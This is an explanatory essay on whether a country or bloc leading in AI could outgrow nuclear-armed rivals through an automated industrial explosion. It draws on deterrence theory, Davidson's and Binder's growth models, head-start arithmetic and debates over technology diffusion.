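# Outgrowing nuclear rivals instead of coercing them after an AI lead

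## What is the argument for outgrowing nuclear rivals?

Outgrowing is a hypothetical way for one country, or a bloc of allied countries, to dominate the world without attacking or threatening anyone. The leader gains a large advantage in artificial intelligence and uses it to automate first its research and then its factories. Its economy then grows so much faster than everyone else's that it ends up producing nearly all of the world's output, while other nuclear powers keep their weapons and borders.

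The argument for outgrowing nuclear rivals is that, if growth is enough, the leader never has to neutralise their weapons. A state that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to conquer or bully, however far behind it has fallen in other respects. A country that tried to use its lead in AI to gain superiority over Russia or China would sooner or later face their nuclear arsenals. Much of the writing on AI and nuclear strategy is therefore about whether AI could neutralise those arsenals, by finding the submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down the missiles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could weaken mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that near-certain retaliation keeps two nuclear powers from launching a large-scale attack on each other.

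### What an AI lead is

The AI leader is the country or bloc with a large lead in both AI and the industry that AI runs. A rival is a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI and not allied with the leader. The United States and China are the usual candidates for leader, and whichever falls behind would be a rival. So would Russia and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons but comparatively small economies.

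Discussions of such a lead usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that works on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine that a state that alone had AGI could perfect hypersonic missiles, fly millions of autonomous combat drones and use the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings against its adversaries' cyber defences. Outgrowing rivals depends instead on AI raising economic output, which is slower and more physical work. An automated researcher can run on existing computer chips, but a factory has to be built, wired and supplied. Growth becomes explosive only when automated factories and robots build more of themselves, a process known as an industrial explosion. As of October 2026, no country is near that point. AI systems do a growing share of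 AI research under human direction, but mines, factories and building sites still depend on human workers.

Rivals might not notice a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point compares its arrival with the first Soviet atomic test. Weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of that test within days and weeks, and even then some officials in Washington did not want to believe it. There is unlikely to be an equivalent way to detect superintelligence. It may also take years to affect the balance of power, since a state has to absorb a technology across its whole economy before gaining much strength from it. But rivals would hardly miss the industrial growth needed to outgrow them, including the new factories, and they would have some time to decide how to respond.

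### What nuclear weapons protect

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that a state does not have to match its enemy's arsenal, so long as enough of its own would survive an attack. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks. Several ways to protect these forces, such as decoys and netting over roads, are cheap and old-fashioned, so a state can fall far behind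 in technology and still be able to strike its attacker's cities.

Nuclear weapons limit what even a much stronger state can demand of a rival that has them. The stronger state can sanction its rival, spy on it and outspend it. But it risks nuclear escalation once it presses on the rival's vital interests, meaning those a state might risk nuclear war to protect, chiefly its territory and the survival of its regime. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Neither advantage has won much compliance from Moscow or Pyongyang on the issues they care about most. Winter-Levy attributes this to a "balance of nerves" that matters more between nuclear powers than the balance of power: the side that cares more about the outcome, and will take the greater risk for it, tends to prevail.

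Nuclear weapons protect rather little below that bound. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. The side with the better conventional forces can generally expect to win a proxy war. They conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI but kept its deterrent, it could still defend its own soil but could no longer police the globe. It could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A foreign economy that grows enormously is a strange case by this standard, because it invades no one but could change a rival's position more than any lost proxy war.

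A rival that wanted to stop such growth would also have to make the leader change course, which is harder than deterring it from acting. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that keep an adversary from starting something from threats that make it act, which he called compellence. In his example, a driver who parks across a road can sit still and leave the other driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who threatens to ram a parked car to make it move has to build up so much speed that he can no longer stop, while still leaving the other driver time to get out of the way. Compellence therefore often requires punishing an adversary until it gives in, whereas deterrence only threatens to punish it if it acts. The side inflicting the punishment must be able to bear doing so for as long as that takes.

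A leader trying to outgrow its nuclear rivals is already growing, and it can refuse a rival's demand to stop simply by carrying on. A flat ultimatum to stop or face a nuclear strike would be hard to believe, since the rival would be destroyed in turn. The rival could instead use brinkmanship, deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war so that the leader backs down first. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes Schelling's phrase for this, "a recognizable risk of war, a risk that one does not completely control". The rival only has to make an accident likely enough that the leader prefers to slow down. The leader's wealth is not obviously an advantage in such a contest, since it may just give the leader more to lose.

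### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument that an AI leader could outgrow its nuclear rivals comes down to five premises.

1. An automated economy can grow very fast.
2. The gap between the leader and its rivals widens.
3. The growth takes nothing that rivals hold.
4. An outgrown rival no longer limits the leader.
5. Rivals do not threaten nuclear war on the way.

The argument depends on premises 1 and 2 together. Fast growth doesn't raise the leader's share of world output if its rivals grow equally fast, and growing faster than them makes little difference for a long time if growth is slow. Suppose the leader and a rival start level, and the leader's output doubles every year while the rival's doubles every two years. After ten years the leader's output is 32 times larger. If the doubling times are 15 and 30 years instead, reaching the same ratio takes 150 years, and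 few governments plan that far ahead or stay in power that long.

Premise 3 separates outgrowing from conquest. An economy that doubles every year uses a great deal of land, metal and energy. If the leader takes these from a rival's territory, it starts the kind of dispute that nuclear deterrents exist for. The resources for growth must therefore be the leader's own, sold willingly by others, or unowned.

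Premise 4 does not follow from the first two. The United States has a 15-fold advantage over Russia and a far larger one over North Korea, yet both countries still deter it. Someone who believes premise 4 has to explain what changes at a ratio of a thousand or a million, either in what the leader can do or in how much it still wants from the rival.

Premise 5 concerns the years when the leader is visibly pulling ahead but its rivals can still ruin it. The leader has to pass through these years even if it would be invulnerable at the end of the process.

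### Where the argument comes from

The goal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The level required depends on the state of the world. According to the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology that would have let its owner dominate everyone in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A large part of the reason is that others now have nuclear weapons.

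The researcher Tom Davidson proposed a non-military route to a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an August 2025 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. If so, he wrote, it could gain that advantage without acting aggressively towards other countries or breaking international norms. He considered two mechanisms: growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger, and the seizure of unclaimed resources, above all in space.

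He thought the United States or China could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading abroad, and he was unsure whether either would make that effort. In the scenario he considered most likely, the United States and its allies would extend their current export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He called the essay speculative and acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

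The need to hoard technology somewhat weakens the claim that nobody is being aggressive. Premise 5 depends on how the rival sees the hoarding. Although export controls are not an attack, a government may not see them as ordinary commerce when a hostile bloc uses them to withhold technology that its future rank depends on.

### The question Davidson set aside

Davidson says at the start and end of the essay that he is leaving out whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop one country from pulling ahead. That is reasonable, since the question only matters if a country could pull ahead in the first place, but it means that the essay supports premises 1 and 2 and not premise 5. He does consider intervention in an appendix on whether a single *company* could outgrow the world. Davidson writes there that the company's own government would have very strong national security reasons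 to step in, because the company could convert its industrial might into military power. A foreign government would have the same reason to intervene, and would be less able to regulate or tax the company.

Commenting on a copy of Forethought's essay on a discussion site, a reader (evidently Daniel Kokotajlo, since he refers to the forecast *AI 2027* as his own) went further than Davidson on the economics. He thought even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, provided the rest of the world did not physically attack it or impose a very strong embargo or blockade.

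Davidson also posted an exchange there with Winter-Levy, who objected to premise 4. Winter-Levy wrote that no amount of growth gives a state a decisive strategic advantage so long as nuclear deterrence holds, because second-strike forces break the link between a state's economic size and its power to impose its preferences. Davidson granted that this was an oversight and offered two replies. He first suggested that the leader could settle space and leave the old nuclear powers their territory on Earth, which would still give it control of nearly everything that matters in the long run. He conceded that this is a bit different from Bostrom's definition. He also argued that a massive economic advantage would bring a massive technological one, which at some point would probably let the leader remove its rivals' second-strike capability.

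The second reply supports premise 4 but weakens premise 5. If growth eventually gives the leader the power to disarm Russia, then Russia has a reason to act early, while its weapons still work, because a promise never to use that power would be hard to enforce later. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem. Under the first reply, the rival keeps its territory, its regime and its deterrent, and loses only a share of future growth that it does not yet have. It is much less clear that a government would risk nuclear war over that. But a rival watching the leader build factories could not tell which outcome to expect, and the leader might not know either.

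## How fast could an automated economy grow?

The American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century, doubling output every 35 years. Electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer all arrived in that time, but *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk about AI and growth, notes that they are hard to spot on a chart of the growth rate. Explosive growth usually means about 30 per cent a year for the whole world, which would double output in under three years. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, a sceptical essay from the American Enterprise Institute, takes this threshold from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The case for growth this fast depends on an industrial explosion.

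### The stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, describes how an automated economy could grow in stages. They expect AI to master desk work before physical work, because desk work is less varied and leaves more data to learn from. In the first stage, AI therefore directs human manual workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch what they do and advise them in real time.

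Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers would raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double output per worker. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average, so running every firm that well would triple output. Moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together, these gains multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* allows a few years for this increase.

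This figure is shaky, and the gain happens only once. Doubling the workers on a building site won't double what they build without more cranes and cement, and part of a top firm's lead comes from its location or brand, which other firms can't copy by following advice.

The next stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long the stock of robots and other machinery would then take to double. The first is based on American manufacturing, which adds about one dollar of value a year for every two dollars of physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in two years. Factories that ran day and night under skilled AI management might need one year or less. The second is based on a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, six times what a manual worker earns.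 It would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, which raises the doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human designers and managers then bring it back to about one year.

They settle on about a year, although an appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

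Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost per robot halves. The same factories could then make twice as many robots, so the growth rate would double. This is superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time. If the number of robots doubled every year at first, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only six years in total, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

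Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. In their final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, since small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. Although flies can replicate that quickly, people may not be able to design a machine that does so and also makes turbines. A country could outgrow its rivals without such machines, because an economy that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years.

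### Calculating the fastest growth rate

The one-year doubling time therefore matters most, and Damon Binder has since tested it against much better data. Binder is a physicist by training and works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. His paper *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which show how much of every industry's product each industry uses to make a dollar's worth of its own, such as the ore, coal and electricity in a dollar of steel. Binder added data on how much equipment each of 398 industries needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. From this he calculated the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

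An invented economy with two industries, metal and machines, shows how the calculation works. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 50 cents' worth of metal. Both industries also need a stock of machines, $2 worth for each dollar of metal made in a year and 50 cents' worth for each dollar of machines. To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $50 of metal, which takes $100 of machines in the metal plants, plus $50 of machines in the machine factories. If a tenth of this $150 stock wears out each year, $15 of the new machines replace old ones and the other $85 expand the stock, so the economy grows at a rate of 57 per cent a year. New machines start making more machines at once, so the growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years.

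With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping fits into one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the extra equipment they need to grow at rate g. Only one value of g, the von Neumann growth rate, lets all the industries grow at the same rate with every industry producing something.

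Binder starts with free labour, then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run their current hours | Plants run day and night, with maintenance stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing replace workers at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
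| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Robots and computing barely slow growth, because they are cheap compared with the workers they replace. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four people and that a server with eight AI chips does the thinking of more than a hundred. If both cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years with plants running their current hours. The worst case may be more expensive than that, since plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000.

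Consumption slows growth far more, roughly halving it, but people can choose to consume less, and Binder expects a geopolitical race to push saving up. He assumes no improvement in technology beyond that needed to replace human workers. A cruder calculation for 16 industrial countries, including the United States, gives an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour, so the result isn't specific to American industry.

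### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has today. In America, construction would have to rise from about 5 per cent of output to 20 per cent, and machinery from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. In the two-industry example, if $120 of the machines start in metal plants and only $30 in machine factories, the factories can make just $60 of machines a year and half the metal plants stand idle. Growth then falls from 57 per cent to 30 per cent until the machine factories catch up.

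The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this changeover for 71 American industries, with living standards held at or above today's. Binder uses energy output to measure the size of the economy, because every industry needs energy and energy production is slow to expand. With plausible saving rates and construction times, energy output first doubles four to five years after full automation, then doubles again in a little over two years.

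Even the slow first doubling would be very fast by historical standards, since world energy use took about a century to grow tenfold. Rivals would see several years of rapid construction before that doubling was complete. The real changeover could take even longer, because Binder's model has a planner who always makes the best investment and robots that work well from the first day. But he points out that an economy might already have shifted towards heavy industry before full automation, which would shorten the changeover.

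Energy could limit growth for longer than the changeover lasts. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own equipment. Solar power takes 1.6 years with today's panels, far longer than steel or machine tools. An economy that ran on these panels could double every 1.4 years at best, compared with 0.6 years on today's fuels. Binder also designs a thin panel that lasts one year instead of 25, and finds that the energy supply could then double in a few weeks. This panel needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder thinks the long supply chains for robots and chips could limit growth more than energy does.

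A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* similarly suggested that chip production might be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the equipment an automated economy needs to be the bottleneck, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. His answer concerns an economy already set up for growth, so chips could still delay growth in the early years.

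### If some work still needs people

All of these growth rates assume that machines can do every job the economy needs. If a product takes 100 hours of work and AI does 95 of them for free, the same workforce can make 20 times as much. After that, output grows only as fast as people get faster at the remaining five hours of work. A few tasks that AI can't do are therefore enough to turn lasting growth into a one-time gain, though a twentyfold gain is still larger than America's present economic lead over Russia.

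Consumers' tastes could have a similar effect. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who argues that people want both shoes and live concerts, not just more of whichever is cheaper. If AI makes shoes much cheaper but hardly changes concerts, people spend a growing share of their income on concerts. The industry that improves slowly then comes to dominate the economy, so explosive growth may slow itself down. This is a good reason to expect lower GDP growth, but it matters less for the balance of power, because a rival would worry about how much steel and energy the leader could produce, regardless of concert prices.

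*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without expanding. Bottlenecks probably include energy production and logistics, and supplementary work probably includes hospitality and literature. Restrepo assumes that AI could do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He proves that the economy then eventually automates every bottleneck, and that people can keep some supplementary jobs without slowing growth.

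In Restrepo's model, output in the long run grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 45 per cent a year. But Restrepo gives no dates for reaching this long run. The model also takes the growth of computing power as given, while the dispute is largely about how fast anyone could build the chips and power stations.

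*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if this feedback, together with the feedback between fields of research, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of other research send output towards infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Growth doesn't explode in Restrepo's model because extra output doesn't buy extra computing power.

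People might also remain a bottleneck by choice. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that growth will come to depend on how much AI work people can check. This limit would keep growth near human speed only if people refused to let AI systems check one another.

### Why many economists expect modest growth

Binder cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for the more common view that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that if machines could do all the work, no combination of scarce resources and building delays would keep growth that low. A low forecast therefore amounts to a prediction that full automation won't happen, and Binder accepts that it may not.

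The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected annual growth up to 2050 to be only 1.5 percentage points higher than with slow AI progress. Added to the usual 2 per cent, that would double output about every 20 years.

*Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft by the economist Tom Cunningham, objects that standard economic models imply far faster growth. He imagines AI systems equal to 100 million workers, doubling in number every year. In a textbook model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by 59 per cent (a factor of 2^(2/3)), though the draft puts the rise at only a third. Equipment then grows too, and he expects output to be doubling roughly every year soon afterwards. But he defines AGI as able to do every task, and treats the survey's "most"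 as close enough. If the bottleneck argument is right, the gap between most tasks and all of them could account for much of the disagreement.

Cunningham also doubts that slow adoption would hold growth back for long. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times larger after five years. An economy that closed only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year would still nearly triple in that time. But potential output depends on robots and chips that the actual economy has to build, and an economy three times its old size would struggle to build 32 times as many.

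In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview from July 2026, Binder doubts that regulation could prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold output ever further below its potential while the rewards for evading them grew. He also argues that competition makes restraint unstable. Competition makes it more likely that some country will grow quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI leader will, since a country can lead in AI while its government still takes years to approve a power line.

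### How likely is it?

The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026) predicts that AI will bring "a new wave of profound economic transformation", but adds that not every AI investment will be profitable. METR's note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years. Physical industry has changed much less. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar reported in 2025 that factories had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

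In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a repost of the interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) comments that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder starts from full automation and doesn't estimate when, or whether, it will happen. Those who give odds rely largely on judgement. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, gives about a 60 per cent chance of growth well above 10 per cent a year.

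Premise 1 therefore depends much more on whether robots can run mines, power stations and factories without people than on which of Binder's doubling times is correct. Once they can, output would grow a thousandfold in about 30 years even in his slowest case, where it doubles every three years, compared with two centuries at the growth rate implied by the survey.

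## Would the gap between the leader and its rivals widen?

An industrial explosion would raise the leader's share of world output only if its rivals grew more slowly or started later. These two cases produce very different gaps.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader and a rival start with equal economies, and the leader's output then doubles every year while the rival's grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of the leader's output to the rival's rises each year by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94. The leader's output is ten times the rival's after about 3.5 years, makes up 99 per cent of their combined output after about 6.9 years, and is a thousand times the rival's after about 10.4 years.

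This assumes that the rival never automates. If it automates one year late, and its output then doubles every year too, the leader gains only one extra doubling. It is twice as large after the first year and still twice as large decades later. Ignoring the little that the rival grows while it waits, a head start of D years with a doubling time of T years gives a lasting ratio of

2^(D/T)

The gap depends on how many times output doubles during the head start. A six-month head start multiplies the leader's output relative to its rivals' by 1.4 if output doubles every year, and by 64 if it doubles every month. To reach 99 per cent of combined output, the leader needs about 6.6 extra doublings. That requires a head start of nearly seven years if output doubles every year, and 20 years in Binder's slowest case.

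A modest lead can become a huge one if growth is superexponential. In his Forethought essay, Davidson gives every country's output the same form:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY0). No real economy could do that, so the equation is only useful for the years before this blow-up time. If the leader starts with 1.5 units of output and the rival with 1, their outputs diverge as follows.

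| Time elapsed, as a share of the leader's blow-up time | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 99% | 150 | 2.9 | 51 |

The rival nearly triples its output but still ends up far behind, because it follows the leader's path a fixed number of years later, and output doubles more times in that period as growth speeds up. Davidson calculates that at today's growth of about 3 per cent, an economy 50 per cent larger than another is 14 years ahead of it. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large as the rival's.

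How much the leader has to grow depends heavily on where it starts. In this model, the ratio of the leader's output to its rival's equals 1 + (R0 − 1)M, where R0 is the starting ratio and M is the leader's output as a multiple of its starting output. A leader that begins 1.5 times as large as its rival has to grow about 200-fold to reach 99 per cent of their combined output. A leader that begins with 51 per cent of that output has to grow 2,400-fold, and physical limits might stop it first.

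Larger economies do not generally grow faster today. Japan and China grew much faster than the larger American economy for long stretches of the twentieth century. Davidson's equation instead describes a world where extra output buys extra robots, which do the work that people do now. Even in that world, a lead might not last. Davidson expects that the leader would eventually run out of technology to discover, and that its rivals would then catch up unless it had used its lead to take resources they could no longer get.

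### Trade, allies and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade freely with each other grow more like one large economy. Davidson accepts this objection. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had the same AI, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. He concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

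He thinks a lead in AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the world total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and even though it industrialised first, it ended up with less than a tenth of world output. Its example shows that a technological lead can greatly raise a country's share, but is weak evidence that any country could produce more than half.

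A bloc already has just over half. Davidson counts the United States at 25 per cent, the EU at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. Losing Australia alone would put the bloc below half. If the bloc kept AGI to itself, it could grow enough to withstand such a loss, but until then it would need almost every member's cooperation.

Each member would also have to consider whether the bloc would later split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split the bloc. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology such as democracy could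 hold a bloc together, or that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

The second of these answers does not help a bloc, and Davidson's own figures give the allies good reason to worry. The United States would start with just under half of the bloc's output, and its lead in AI would soon raise that share above half. Its allies would be helping to build an economy that could outgrow them next, with only shared values to prevent it.

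No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what these companies know. Davidson suggests that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, so a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

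Whether losses are split evenly matters a lot here. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while everyone else lost a quarter, its share would drop to 40 per cent. A leader that relied on foreign chipmaking machines could easily lose more than a rival whose factories used older chips.

### Why the leader would have to block copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to invent each technology, while those behind can buy, copy or steal it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI made similar models much easier for others to build when it announced its o1 model with a graph showing that it did better when given more computing power to answer. Rivals can train their own models on the output of any AI that the leader sells access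 to, and take apart any robot or chip they get hold of.

Ordinary business would spread the technology even without spies. After AGI, American firms would have a vast supply of intellectual work to sell, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. For example, Davidson expects American AI to direct German workers in German factories, because both sides would gain so much from it. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany and would build the next ones there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

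The leader's firms would have no reason to limit their sales abroad. When an American company sells a robot to a foreign buyer, people in the buyer's country also learn something about making robots, which lowers America's share of future output. The seller doesn't bear that loss, so it makes the sale anyway. Davidson therefore thinks the government would have to ban such sales or charge foreigners for what they learn, and that either would require a great deal of coordination. A ban would make America poorer in the short run and might lose it customers to Chinese AI companies. It would also be hard to reconcile with American ideas about free trade and friendly democracies.

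Davidson considers allied export controls the most likely way a leader might come to hoard its technology. He describes one other way, in which a small group seizes power in the leading country and uses obedient AI systems to run both the government and the economy. AI companies could also instruct their systems not to help foreigners copy American products, though Davidson leaves open whether that would work. He says he is more uncertain about diffusion than about anything else in the essay.

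### Could a six-month lead be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the comments on the essay that even a small country could outgrow everyone. He thinks Davidson overrates copying, because people leak, spy and reverse-engineer at human speed. If the leader were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals' engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks once AI does the research, since no human employees would know the secrets.

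Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, because an engineer with a finished product to study has a head start over one with nothing. The two then realised that Kokotajlo was assuming only the leader had superintelligence, while Davidson was assuming its rivals also had powerful AI, if somewhat worse. This difference matters a lot under the head-start formula. If growth and copying speed up together, the rival stays the same number of doublings behind and the ratio doesn't change. If only growth speeds up, a delay of the same number of months contains more doublings every year, so the ratio grows.

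Davidson moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. He estimated that at the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead could be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. Even with the help of Chinese AI, Germany might then be too slow to copy American technology. But he expected the rapid improvement in software to end eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as anyone's. If the industrial explosion continued for years after that, Germany could catch up.

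Kokotajlo expects the two processes to overlap. In his example, which he concedes is unlikely, Israel has superintelligence and the United States needs another six months to get it. Israel sells drugs, films and software to the world and spends the money on minerals and factories. By the time the United States catches up in AI, Israel has more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity and can stop trading with everyone else.

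In this scenario, a state with 1 per cent of world output would have to double its economy about every four weeks to match the rest of the world within six months, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. Binder's fastest doubling time with roughly today's machinery is half a year. Trade would help, since Israel could buy foreign equipment as well as build its own, but the scenario still depends on machines closer to the self-copying nanotechnology that Davidson and Hadshar put in their final stage. Kokotajlo gives a 5 to 50 per cent chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like this in under three months.

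Existing companies could also slow a small leader down. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with whoever came second. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could pay ASML's suppliers to help it build its own machines in under six months. Davidson doubted this, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

It is also unclear why the winner would be a country. An Israeli AI company, for example, would do most of its business abroad, and its factories in Germany would add to German output and pay German taxes. Kokotajlo compared such factories to the mines and railways that Europeans built in their colonies, where local people gained little from having them nearby. Davidson found the comparison chilling but still thought a government would have to restrict trade for its own country to pull ahead. The two largely agree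 that a long enough monopoly on superintelligence would let its owner outgrow everyone else, but they disagree about whether anyone could keep one that long.

### A second Great Divergence?

The last comparable event was the Industrial Revolution, and poorer countries did not catch up quickly. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri measured how long 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries over two centuries. Poor countries now get new technology sooner than they used to. The internet reached them about six years after it reached rich countries. But rich and poor countries now differ more in how much they use a technology once they have it.

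How widely a country uses automation matters more than when the technology first arrives. A chatbot reaches a poor country almost at once, whereas robots need capital, reliable electricity and skilled managers. Low wages also make robots a bad investment. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces an American paid $65,000, but loses $48,000 a year if it replaces a Malawian paid $2,000. If the leading economies grew by 18 per cent a year and a follower grew by 3 per cent until it automated ten years later, the ratio of their output to the follower's would roughly quadruple, and it would stay at that level even if both then grew equally fast.

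Some followers might never complete the change. Rasmus Andersen, author of the *AGI Growth Atlas*, notes that much of the world has still not fully adopted electricity. The few countries that did catch up mostly started by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and automation could close off that route. But AI might also help latecomers, for example by doing the work of chemical engineers whom a Nigerian factory can't find.

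It is less clear how much of this applies to nuclear rivals. North Korea has much in common with the followers in this history, but China already has plenty of factories, engineers and industrial robots. A government that feared being outgrown could also build robots whether or not they were profitable.

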